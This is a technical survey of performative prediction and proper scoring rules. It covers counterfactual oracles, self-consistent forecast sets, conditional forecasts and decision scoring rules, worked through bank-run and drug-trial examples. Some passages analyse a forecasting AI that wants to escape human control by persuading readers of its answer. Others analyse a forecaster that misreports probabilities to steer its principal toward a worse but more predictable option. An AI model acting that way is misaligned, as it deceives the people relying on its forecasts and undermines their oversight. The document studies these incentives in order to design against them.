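Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to improve a score. A forecaster can learn, by fitting the outcomes that people produce now, or steer, by changing what people do so that the outcomes become easier to fit. Suppose the newspaper has been printing 0.1, and runs have occurred at 10% of banks, which gives it an expected score of −0.09. Judged against those outcomes, a forecast of 1 would have an expected score of −0.9. But after depositors reacted to it, its expected score would be −0.054, which is better than the newspaper's current score. A forecaster who also steers would therefore switch to 1 at once, while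 one who only learns would keep printing 0.1.

A training method that holds the outcomes fixed at each step leads to fixed points because it ignores the forecaster's influence on the event. Its updates depend only on how far the report is from the true chance, so it can settle only where the forecast is accurate. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, name the method after the stop gradient, a common programming instruction that makes training software treat a quantity as a constant. Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar result for prediction markets, where the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader is small.

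Such training does not always converge. For a single probability under the quadratic score, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees that refitting converges if the slope of f always stays below 1 in absolute value. In one of their counterexamples, which works like the social distancing example, refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever. When f is smooth but falls steeply, full refitting overshoots the fixed point by more each time, but a forecast that moves only a little towards f(r) in each round converges to it.

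Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that AI systems trained in this way could be safer, because their forecasts are honest and nothing selects a fixed point to serve a goal. The starting forecast determines which fixed point they reach. If a newspaper's first model happened to forecast 0.61, there would eventually be runs at 90% of banks, compared with 10% if it forecast 0.59. Someone who understood the process could set the starting forecast to get the result they wanted.

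The outcomes a stable forecast produces never contradict it, so the data also never show that a better fixed point exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can score far worse than optimal ones, and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. In Perdomo's most extreme case, forecasts pass every calibration test, explain none of the variation in outcomes, and have the largest squared error of any forecast available. But seeking the optimum brings back the incentive to steer outcomes, so a principal who wants honest forecasts can't simply train for the best score.

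### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) keep the forecaster from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts by removing its influence over anything that earns it a reward. They call their design a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI system that only answers questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape human control, and that some answer would persuade people to release it.

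1. The principal asks for a quantity that an automatic system can later measure, and the oracle gives an answer.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the draw erases it, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

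The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by reporting what it believes will happen if nobody does. It earns nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because its episode is over by the time anyone reads the answer. The answer to the bank question is the baseline, meaning the chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. If the baseline is 0.4, the oracle reports 0.4, and it gains nothing by choosing a figure that would calm or alarm depositors.

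Most of the time people do read the answer, and then it may be wrong. A printed forecast of 0.4 lowers the chance of a run to 0.355. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment produced larger errors. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict almost perfectly the profits of companies whose forecasts nobody saw. But for a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, a published prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8, while a prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

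The method also needs many questions, because only erased answers are scored. If the newspaper erases one answer in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. An oracle also has a reason to predict accurately whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment even when the prediction is erased. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the design to systems that learn to continue a sequence and have no reward function. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so the principal loses no real answers.

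Other forecasts can bring back the influence that erasure removes. If the principal asks a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first oracle will predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but a newspaper can't enforce that rule on its competitors. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the design's safety depends on both the exact counterfactual and how several oracles interact. Readers may also notice an erasure. If a newspaper prints a figure for the bank every morning, a blank space might start a run.

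Restricting the possible answers does not substitute for erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe to read. An oracle that could answer only 0.1 or 0.9 would still determine whether the bank failed by choosing between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design is worst suited to questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

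### Does the answer describe the right world?

Heitzig has a more basic objection to counterfactual answers. They assume that the reader never learns the answer, and anyone who has read it knows that this is false. A depositor who sees 0.4 in the newspaper wants to know how likely a run is now that everyone else has seen the forecast too, but 0.4 is the counterfactual oracle's estimate of how likely a run would be if nobody had seen it.

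Whether a forecast that comes true once announced is useful depends on what the reader wants to do with it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. A health minister deciding whether to fight an epidemic needs to know how bad it would get if nobody acted, and an accurate public forecast could fail to show this. If a warning of a severe epidemic would lead to precautions that kept it mild, the warning would prove false, while a forecast of a mild epidemic might come true only if people took precautions anyway.

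A reader who knows f, and so knows how others will react, can also correct the counterfactual answer by working out that 0.4 would become 0.355 once printed. But few depositors know f. If they all made the correction, they would react to the corrected figure, and f would no longer describe their behaviour. The objection is therefore strongest when many people read a forecast and each has to guess what the others will do.

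### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's alternative lets the forecast influence events but doesn't let the oracle choose how. The oracle reports a set C of probabilities instead of a single number. The chance of the event once readers have seen C is f(C). A set with one member works like an ordinary forecast, so f({0.9}) equals f(0.9). The empty set ∅ stands for refusing to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

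The obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and have no member in common, so no single smallest set satisfies it, and the oracle would again have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also satisfies it while telling readers nothing. Heitzig therefore asks for more. A reader who learns C may narrow it to any part of C and act on that part alone. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains every chance that could result from such a reading, and no others:

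C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The smallest such set can be built up from nothing. Take a baseline of 0.4.

1. The only part of the empty set is the empty set itself, and the reaction to it is 0.4. So 0.4 goes in.
2. Announcing 0.4 leads to a chance of 0.355. So 0.355 goes in.
3. The reactions to 0.355 alone, and to 0.4 and 0.355 together, go in next, and so on.

Each new member is a reaction to something already in the set, so every strongly self-consistent set must contain it. A larger set has more parts and so at least as many possible reactions. Under this condition, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest self-consistent set, even if f is discontinuous. The oracle must report that set, so it has no choice of forecast. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

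The smallest set can be awkward to read. In Heitzig's example of a startup whose founder finds vague forecasts unsettling, it consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and separate points up to 0.40. Heitzig therefore suggests allowing only intervals and filling any gaps at each step. The resulting interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that refitting would reach from there, provided that f is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual figures in it.

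For the bank, f increases between 0.1 and 0.9. With a baseline of 0.4, refitting gives 0.355, 0.304, 0.250 and eventually 0.1, so the oracle reports "between 0.1 and 0.4". With a baseline of 0.7, it reports "between 0.7 and 0.9". Heitzig also proposes an even-handed version that must include every fixed point as well as the baseline. The table shows what the newspaper would print under each method if the baseline were 0.4 and depositors reacted to ranges as just described.

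| Method | Printed forecast | Chance of a run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the quadratic score | 1 | 0.946 |
| Refit repeatedly, starting from 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.4 | 0.355 |
| Smallest self-consistent interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.355 |
| Even-handed interval | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Heitzig leaves open whether the even-handed or the smallest interval is better. The even-handed interval favours no fixed point, but it gives depositors very little information. The smallest interval is more informative, but it depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline of 0.59 produces the interval from 0.1 to 0.59, while a baseline of 0.61 produces one from 0.61 to 0.9. Heitzig regards this jump as correct, because a reader who started from those baselines would end up at different fixed points. But an oracle that could shade its estimate of the baseline by two points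 could still choose between the two intervals.

Depositors might instead find "between 10% and 40%" more frightening than "40%", because the range suggests that nobody knows what is going on. If that announcement raised the chance of a run to 0.65, the interval would have to include 0.65 and then every figure up to 0.9.

In Heitzig's proposal, a neural network predicts what would happen after each possible announcement, and a fixed search procedure uses those predictions to find the set. Developers would train the network only for accuracy, without rewarding it for what the search finds. Heitzig suggests the same procedure as a tie-breaker for the Scientist AI described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which a later section examines.

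The search relies on predictions about many announcements, but the newspaper prints only one and sees only what follows it. Heitzig lists estimating the reactions to the others as an open problem. Occasionally erasing the forecast, as in the counterfactual oracle, would let the newspaper check the baseline, but it would not show how depositors would have reacted to the ranges the newspaper never printed.

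## Forecasts conditional on each possible decision

A forecast of a surge in infections changes the chance of a surge mainly by changing what policymakers do. If it has no other influence, a government can avoid this feedback by asking for a separate forecast for each decision, one with social distancing and one without. Both conditional forecasts can be right whatever policymakers decide. But the government will see the result of only one decision, and a forecaster who knows this can influence which forecast the government can test.

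### Why conditional forecasts can be right

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) uses a milder version of the social distancing example. The chance of a surge is 0.8 if policymakers do nothing and 0.25 if they impose distancing, which they do whenever the forecast exceeds 0.5. As in the original, no single forecast is accurate, because each one leads to a decision that makes it wrong. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by reporting 0.5, which is 0.3 too low.

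Now suppose the forecaster reports a 0.8 chance of a surge if policymakers do nothing and a 0.25 chance if they impose distancing. Policymakers choose distancing because its figure is lower, and the chance of a surge is 0.25, as forecast. The forecast of 0.8 would also have been right if they had done nothing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes forecasts of this kind when it gives future temperatures for each of several emission scenarios.

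Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call an outcome forecast-invariant if, once the decision is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome's probability. In their first theorem, they prove that if the forecast can influence the outcome only through the decision, the outcome is forecast-invariant and a correct set of conditional forecasts always exists. If the forecast can also influence the outcome directly, some possible reactions to it make every set of conditional forecasts wrong.

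In the proof, the forecast makes itself wrong through the bypass. Suppose the public, as well as the decision-maker, reacts to the forecast. If the forecast chance of a surge without distancing is above 0.5, people stay at home and the actual chance falls to 0.4. Otherwise they go out as usual and the actual chance is 0.8. No forecast for that option can then be right. The theorem shows only that a diagram with a bypass cannot guarantee a correct forecast. One may still exist, as in the bank run, where three different forecasts were accurate even though depositors reacted to the newspaper directly.

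If a forecast can affect the outcome other than through government policy, for example by changing public behaviour, the forecaster can condition on that too and give a forecast for each combination of policy and behaviour. But this requires many more forecasts, and the government controls only the policy. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that instead used horizons too short for new interventions to affect the figures much.

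Conditional forecasts are also easier to learn from data. A forecaster that refits a single figure to the latest outcomes keeps alternating between 0.8 and 0.25. If it keeps a separate figure for each decision, and policymakers sometimes make each decision, one round of refitting on enough data gives 0.8 and 0.25, and later rounds leave them unchanged. But if policymakers always impose distancing, the forecaster never gets data to correct its figure for doing nothing.

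### Talking down an option

A company can afford to test one of two drugs. The heart drug has a 0.5 chance of passing its trial and the eye drug has a 0.25 chance. The company values the two successes equally, so it tests the drug with the higher reported chance. It pays the forecaster the quadratic score, with k = 1, only on the forecast for the drug it tests. The two probabilities come from a 2010 example by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm.

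If the forecaster is honest, the company tests the heart drug and the expected score is −0.25. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the heart drug and 0.25 for the eye drug. The company then tests the eye drug, and the expected score is

−(0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²) ≈ −0.19.

The forecaster gains about 0.06 by telling a lie that halves the company's chance of success. Under the logarithmic score, which Othman and Sandholm used, the same lie raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

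The forecaster isn't penalized for the lie, because nobody tests the heart drug. It could report 0 instead of 0.2 and get the same score. Overstating the eye drug's chances would lower its expected score, because the company does test that drug. For example, reporting 0.55 for the eye drug and 0.5 for the heart drug has an expected score of −0.28, which is worse than the score for honesty. The forecaster's record won't show the lie either. If it tells the same lie about many pairs of drugs, a quarter of the tested drugs will pass their trials, as forecast.

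The forecaster prefers the eye drug because its result is easier to predict. In the table, the eye drug's chance stays at 0.25 while the heart drug's varies.

| Heart drug's chance | Drug tested after honest reports | Expected score if honest | Expected score after talking down the better drug | Better for the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Eye | −0.1875 | −0.0900 | Talking down the eye drug |
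| 0.40 | Heart | −0.2400 | −0.1875 | Talking down the heart drug |
| 0.50 | Heart | −0.2500 | −0.1875 | Talking down the heart drug |
| 0.75 | Heart | −0.1875 | −0.1875 | No difference |
| 0.90 | Heart | −0.0900 | −0.1875 | Honesty |

Under the quadratic score, the forecaster gains by understating the better drug's chance of success whenever the two drugs' chances add up to less than 1. If the principal wants to prevent the event, the forecaster gains by overstating the better option's risk whenever the two chances add up to more than 1. In the social distancing example, they add up to 1.05, so the forecaster can gain by claiming that distancing would lead to a surge with probability 0.85. Policymakers then do nothing, which raises the chance of a surge from 0.25 to 0.8. The forecast of 0.8 for doing nothing is accurate, and the forecaster's expected score rises from about −0.19 to −0.16.

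These lies can do far more damage than those of the weather forecaster, who misreported only when the mayor was nearly indifferent between the venues. The drug forecaster gains most when the worse drug is almost certain to fail, because its failure is then easy to predict. If the eye drug had a 0.01 chance of success, getting the company to choose it by understating the heart drug's chance would raise the forecaster's expected score from −0.25 to about −0.01 and cut the company's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.01.

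As with the petrol forecast, raising k does not help, and the company can't deduct the forecaster's stake. To calculate the stake, it would already have to know both drugs' chances.

The same incentive can arise when many people decide for themselves. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on one route hard to predict. It can forecast a terrible jam there so that drivers take a more predictable route. *Joint Scoring Rules* raises the problem for AI systems that developers restrict to making predictions. Asking such a system what would happen under each possible action removes its reason to influence outcomes directly, but gives it a reason to steer people towards actions with predictable results.

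### Accuracy on the chosen and untaken options

Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts observationally correct if it is right about every decision the principal might take after hearing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about every other decision. The forecaster who understates the heart drug's chance is observationally correct, since the eye drug does have a 0.25 chance, but counterfactually wrong.

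If the principal's choice involves no randomness, no score can make complete honesty the only best policy. For example, two forecasters might both give the heart drug a 0.5 chance, while one gives the eye drug 0.25 and the other gives it 0.1. Either set of reports leads the company to test the heart drug, and both forecasters have the same expectations for that trial. They therefore agree on which set of reports would earn more, even if the payment depends on the figure for the eye drug, so they can't both strictly prefer their own reports.

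A principal with a deterministic rule can hope at most for quasi-strict propriety. A score is quasi-strictly proper for a given decision rule if it meets two conditions:

- an honest report is among the forecaster's best reports;
- every best report is right about any decision that the principal might take after hearing it.

The forecaster may still be wrong about the untaken options, but it gains nothing from being wrong. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) adjusted Othman and Sandholm's definition to allow for ties. If both drugs have a 0.5 chance, a forecaster who reports 0.4 for one of them does the company no harm, and the revised definition permits this report.

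The ordinary quadratic score is not quasi-strictly proper for the company's rule, because an honest report does not maximize the forecaster's expected score when the chances are 0.5 and 0.25.

### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved that no score is quasi-strictly proper under the following conditions.

1. There is one forecaster, and its score doesn't depend on what anyone else reports.
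2. The principal follows the max rule. She always takes the decision that the reports make look best, and she sees the result of that decision only.
3. The score is symmetric, so it does not favour particular outcomes or decisions. Under a symmetric score, a forecast of 0.8 earns as much when the event happens as a forecast of 0.2 earns when it doesn't.

Suppose there are two drugs, and each can only pass or fail. Boeken and colleagues, generalising another of Othman and Sandholm's results, show that a proper score for this kind of rule can use the forecast for an option that isn't chosen only through its effect on the decision. The payment therefore depends on the forecast for the tested drug and the result. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports a chance of p for the drug that the company tests.

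The forecaster can get the worse drug tested by understating the better one's chances, so honesty is optimal only if G never falls as p rises. By symmetry, G(p) = G(1 − p), so a rise in either half of the range would mean a fall in the other. G must therefore be flat. As with any scoring rule, a flat G gives every report the same expected score, so the forecaster has no reason to be accurate even about the drug the company tests.

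Chen and Kash found a condition that applies to every decision rule, including random ones. A score can be proper for a rule only if an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of all the conditional probabilities together. The drug example violates this condition. While the heart drug's chance is below 0.25, the honest forecaster's expected score stays at −0.1875, because the company tests the eye drug. Above 0.25 the score starts to fall, and a convex curve can't be flat and then fall.

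Each known escape gives up one of the conditions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes paying two or more forecasters according to how much better each one predicts than the others. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the principal towards a decision whose outcome is easy to predict, because this helps all the forecasters equally.

Chen and Kash proved that a strictly proper score exists if every decision always has some chance of being taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) add that strict propriety requires this condition, so the principal must sometimes take a decision she believes is bad.

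**The symmetric score.** If the company adds a bonus of 1 for a successful trial, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25, while understating the heart drug's chances has an expected score of only 0.0625. The bonus gives the forecaster a share in the company's success. Chen and colleagues go further and ask the forecaster for a recommendation instead of probabilities. The drawback is that the principal has to specify how much she values each outcome. That is easy when a drug can only pass or fail, but *Joint Scoring Rules* notes that specifying human values is a famously hard part of aligning AI.

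The company sees a result only for the drug it tests. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists three ways around this problem: scores based on substitute outcomes, scores based on outcomes that arrive before the decision, and Boutilier's compensation rules. But as Chen and colleagues point out, Boutilier assumed that the decision doesn't affect the event. That was true of the mayor's choice of venue, but it isn't true here because the company's decision determines which drug gets tested.

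### When the score has to work for any decision rule

Boeken and colleagues proved a more general impossibility in 2025. Othman and Sandholm's theorem covers one decision rule and symmetric scores. The newer theorem covers ordinary scores, symmetric or not, that meet one condition. Honest forecasts of some events must score higher on average than honest forecasts of others, and a slightly wrong forecast must be able to have an average score between the two. Familiar scores such as the quadratic and logarithmic meet this condition. For any such score, there is some way of reacting to forecasts that makes the forecaster prefer to be wrong even about the option the principal takes.

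Suppose the company prefers to test the heart drug, and switches to the eye drug only if the heart drug's reported chance is at most 0.4 and the eye drug's is at least 0.4. The true chances are still 0.5 and 0.25. Honest reports lead the company to test the heart drug, and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both, the company tests the eye drug. Overstating the eye drug's chance by 0.15 lowers the expected score by 0.0225, but at −0.21 it is still better than the score from honest reports. The company tests the worse drug and learns neither drug's true chance, whereas under the max rule the forecast for the tested drug was accurate.

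A bonus for success would make the forecaster honest in this case, but it fails under other decision rules. Suppose the company tests the heart drug only if its reported chance is at least 0.6, perhaps because the trial is expensive, and otherwise tests the eye drug. With a bonus of 1, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.0625, because the company tests the eye drug, but reporting 0.6 for the heart drug raises this to 0.24. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a score designed for a rule the principal has announced and will follow. But a principal who is vague about how she will use the forecasts, or who changes her mind after hearing them, can't rely on any ordinary score.

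Random decisions alone do not restore honesty either. Boeken and colleagues let the company choose a drug by coin toss a third of the time and otherwise follow the rule with the 0.4 thresholds. Every forecast now has some chance of being tested, but reporting 0.4 for both drugs still raises the forecaster's expected score from about −0.24 to −0.22. To restore honesty this way, the company must also adjust the payments for how likely it was to take each decision.

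Their own solution pools several independent outcomes and penalises only inaccuracy, as in the example of the two towns with petrol shortages. Under the rule with the 0.4 thresholds, honest reports then have an average penalty of zero, and reporting 0.4 for both drugs has a penalty of 0.0225. But a single drug trial provides only one result, and this method needs several.

Even with enough results, this method does not ensure a good decision when the company follows the max rule. A forecaster that reports 0.2 for the heart drug and 0.25 for the eye drug is accurate about the eye drug, which is the one the company tests, so its average penalty is zero, the same as an honest forecaster's. It no longer gains by understating the heart drug's chances, but it also loses nothing, so owning even a few shares in the eye drug's manufacturer would give it a reason to understate them.

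## Randomised decisions and shares of the result

The drug forecaster gains by understating the heart drug's chance because the company tests only the drug that looks better, and the eye drug's result is easier to predict. A company with a single forecaster can respond by sometimes testing the drug that looks worse and adjusting the payments to match, or by giving the forecaster a share of the result, so that a better drug is worth more to them than an easier forecast.

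### Dividing the score by the decision's probability

Suppose the company tests the drug with the higher reported chance with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The heart drug's chance of success is still 0.5 and the eye drug's 0.25. Random testing alone does not make honest reporting the forecaster's best choice. Under the quadratic score with k = 1, honest reports have an expected score of −0.244, but reporting 0.2 for the heart drug raises it to −0.203.

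Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), solve this by dividing the score by the probability that the company gave to the drug it tested. Call these probabilities d₁ for the heart drug and d₂ for the eye drug, and let E₁ and E₂ be the expected scores of the two forecasts if the company were certain to test them. The forecaster then expects

d₁ · (E₁/d₁) + d₂ · (E₂/d₂) = E₁ + E₂.

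The probabilities cancel, so the expected score is the same as if the company tested both drugs and scored both forecasts, even though the reports still influence which drug it tests. Each forecast then has its own strictly proper score, so only honest reports maximise the expected score. In the example, honest reports have an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. Reporting 0.2 for the heart drug lowers this by 0.3² = 0.09.

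Chen and colleagues (2014) compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the rest. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

The forecaster doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. The company can read the reports first, choose any probabilities above zero, and then divide by them. It therefore gets honest forecasts for both drugs without announcing a decision rule or putting a value on success. The method also works when a trial has more than two possible results.

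With a single forecaster, the requirement that every drug have some chance of being tested has exceptions, but they are of little use. Under the quadratic score, for example, a report of exactly 0.5 scores −0.25 whether the drug passes or fails, so the company could award that score without running the trial. Chen and colleagues prove that every such exception has reports arbitrarily close to it that would require the company to give every drug some chance of being tested.

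### What randomising costs

The company can test the worse drug less often, but the payments then become more extreme. The table assumes honest reports and k = 1.

| Chance of testing the eye drug | Fall in the overall chance of success | Score if the company tests the eye drug and it passes | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | −5.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | −56 | 2.84 |
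| 0.001 | 0.00025 | −563 | 9.05 |

The expected score is −0.4375 in every row, so a risk-neutral forecaster with unlimited funds would not care which row applied. A real forecaster might be unable to pay 563, and a cautious one might choose reports that reduce the risk instead of reporting its beliefs.

The company can take on the risk itself by paying [1 − (r − y)²] divided by the probability of the test. The forecaster then never owes anything, but the company may have to pay as much as 1 divided by the smallest probability it uses. A company with a budget of 100 therefore can't give either drug less than a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case payment has no limit if the probability of some decision can be arbitrarily close to zero. The expected payment doesn't depend on the probabilities, so they advise a principal to make her preferred decision as likely as her budget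 allows.

A 1% chance of running the less promising trial may be acceptable in exchange for good forecasts, but not if one of the options is disastrous, such as giving patients a drug that the forecaster expects to kill them. The principal can exclude options she already knows are terrible, but if she excludes one because of what the forecaster reports about it, she weakens the forecaster's reason to report honestly.

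The decision maker must also keep her promise to follow the draw. If the forecaster says that the heart drug is twice as likely to succeed but the draw selects the eye drug, the company will be tempted to test the heart drug anyway. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment may not be credible. Suppose the forecaster expects the company to ignore the draw, always test the drug that looks better, and divide the score by 0.9. Honest reports then have an expected score of −0.28, and understating the heart drug's chances raises it to −0.21, so the forecaster again has a reason to misreport.

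This method also requires the principal to know how likely each decision was. That is easy if she makes the draw herself, but not if the forecast influences the choices of thousands of drivers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that an unbiased estimate of the adjusted score would be enough, but it is unclear whether one exists. In simulations with 2 to 46 outcomes, dividing by estimated probabilities gave a biased score, although the bias shrank as the number of outcomes grew.

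### Paying a share of the result

A company that doesn't want to test the worse drug can pay the forecaster a fixed share s of the result. Suppose the company values a successful trial at 1 and a failed one at 0. The forecaster expects to be paid 0.5s if the company tests the heart drug and 0.25s if it tests the eye drug, so the forecaster wants it to test the heart drug. Any positive share has this effect. The company doesn't have to randomise, and it has no reason to break a promise to follow the forecaster's advice, because they both want to test the better drug.

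However, a fixed share gives the forecaster no reason to report the chances accurately. Reports of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same trial, and so to the same payment, as reports of 0.5 and 0.25. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that a principal can learn more by selling shares at a rising price.

Suppose the forecaster can buy any fraction of the project, from none of it to all of it. The price starts at 0 and rises steadily, so that a forecaster who already owns a fraction x pays for the next small piece at a rate of x for the whole project. A forecaster who believes that the chosen drug will succeed with probability p keeps buying until the price reaches p. It then owns a fraction p, for which it has paid p²/2, and its expected profit is

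p · p − p²/2 = p²/2.

This is 0.125 for the heart drug and about 0.03 for the eye drug. The forecaster therefore recommends the heart drug and buys half of the project, from which the company can infer that the chance of success is 0.5.

The forecaster can also simply report r and let the company work out the purchase. Its payment is then ry − r²/2. Because y is either 0 or 1, this equals

−½(r − y)² + ½y,

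which is a quadratic score with k = ½ plus half of the result. The bonus for success in the previous section was therefore a sale of shares at rising prices, on twice this scale.

The slope of the curve G at p is the fraction of the project that a forecaster with belief p owns. G must never fall as p rises, so this fraction must never be negative. A forecaster who owned a negative fraction would profit from failure and recommend the worse drug. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every payment rule that elicits the best decision gives or sells the forecaster shares in the principal's result.

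The principal can also use shares when it will receive more information after the report but before the decision. For example, the company might be waiting for the result of a safety test. The forecaster then makes one recommendation for each possible test result and, for each recommendation, receives shares that pay only if that result occurs. The company can also ask for a forecast of the safety test and pay an ordinary quadratic score for it, since neither the report nor the choice of drug affects that test.

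If the decision doesn't affect the event, as with the mayor's choice of venue, the principal can even pay for advice she rejects. *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a score equal to the value the recommended action would have had, given what happened. The drug company can't use this score, because it never learns how the untested drug would have done.

### What a share cannot elicit

When a trial can only pass or fail, the company can work out the probability of each result from the expected value. With more possible results, it can't. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule always elicits the best decision, it can't also give the forecaster a strict reason to reveal anything about the chosen option's results beyond their expected value, such as the variance or the probability of a particular side effect.

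Suppose a drug can fail, help some patients or cure nearly all of them, and the company values these results at 0, 0.5 and 1. Drug A is certain to help some patients. Drug B is equally likely to fail or to cure nearly all patients, so both drugs are worth 0.5 on average.

1. If an honest forecast of A earned more than an honest forecast of B, the forecaster would still prefer A after a tiny improvement in B had made B the better drug. The two forecasts must therefore earn the same.
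2. The same argument applies to any forecast that is a mixture of these two, since it also has an average value of 0.5.
3. The surface G is therefore flat between the two forecasts. As with the straight stretches of a curve in the first section, the forecaster can report one mixture instead of another without losing anything.

The share must also be a share of what the principal wants. She doesn't need to list the value of every outcome in advance, since the payment depends only on the outcome that occurs, but she must value that one correctly. Suppose a successful heart drug would be worth $100 million and a successful eye drug $300 million. The company should then test the eye drug, which is worth $75 million on average, rather than the heart drug, which is worth $50 million. A forecaster whose share is based on passing the trial will still recommend the heart drug, which is more likely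 to pass. Its advice will also ignore harms that appear years after the payment or that nobody measures.

Chen and colleagues extend the method to principals who don't just maximise an average value. They show that a single forecaster can be paid to recommend the principal's favourite option exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent her preferences. This condition covers principals who maximise an average value, but excludes any who would rather toss a coin between two options than choose either one, perhaps because a lottery seems fairer.

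### Adding a small accuracy bonus

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij found in 2025 that a principal can get both the best decision and a fully accurate forecast for it if she knows that no two options are close in value. Suppose that she values every outcome between 0 and 1, and that the expected values of any two options differ by more than Δ. She pays the forecaster

the value of the result + Δ × an accuracy score,

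where the accuracy score is strictly proper and lies between 0 and 1. Steering her to a worse option costs the forecaster more than Δ through the first term and can't gain it more than Δ through the second. The forecaster therefore wants her to choose the best option, and once she has done so it can raise its payment only by being accurate about that option. It still has no reason to be accurate about the others.

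In the example with the heart and eye drugs, the gap is 0.25, and Boeken and colleagues note that any weight below 0.25 works for the quadratic score. With a weight of 0.2 and an accuracy score of 1 − (r − y)², an honest forecaster expects a total of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Understating the heart drug's chances would reduce the expected total to 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41.

For pass-or-fail trials, the company doesn't need to know the gap. With a weight of w, an honest forecaster expects p − wp(1 − p), plus a constant. If w is at most 1, this never falls as p rises, so the forecaster never prefers the worse drug.

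The gap matters when there are more than two possible results. Suppose drug B has a 0.55 chance of curing nearly all patients and otherwise fails, so it is worth 0.55 on average, while A is still worth 0.5 for certain. Let the accuracy score be 1 minus half the sum of the squared errors. Honest forecasts score 1 for A and an average of about 0.75 for B. With a weight of 0.25 on accuracy, the forecaster expects a total of 0.75 if the company chooses A and about 0.74 if it chooses B, so it understates the value of B, the better drug. A weight below 0.05, the difference in value between the drugs, prevents this.

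This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, whose argument depends on options that are almost equally good. But a principal who asks for forecasts because she doesn't know how good her options are may not know how large the gap between them is either. Boeken and colleagues suggest that she might assume a gap when deciding whether to take a "high-risk, high-reward" action, such as a risky operation. That seems doubtful in general, since the risk and the reward may roughly cancel out. A cautious principal will choose a small Δ, which makes the reward for accuracy small. With a weight of 0.05, misreporting a trial's chance of success by 0.1 lowers the forecaster's expected payoff by only 0.0005, when a success is worth 1.

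### A forecaster who wants the worse option

Suppose the forecaster owns stock in the eye drug's manufacturer and gains b if the company tests that drug. Chen and colleagues state that their forecasters have no preferences between decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer, and Boeken and colleagues, also leave such preferences out of their models. The calculations below, which add a stake to their payment rules, do not come from any of these papers.

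Take inverse-probability scoring first, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Honest reports give the eye drug a 0.1 chance of being tested. To raise this to 0.9, the forecaster has to make the eye drug look at least slightly better than the heart drug. The cheapest way is to move both reports to the midpoint, about 0.375. Each report is then wrong by 0.125, which lowers the expected score by

k(0.125² + 0.125²) = 0.03125k.

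The forecaster gains 0.8b from the higher chance of a test. Lying therefore pays once b exceeds 0.03125k/0.8, or about 0.039k.

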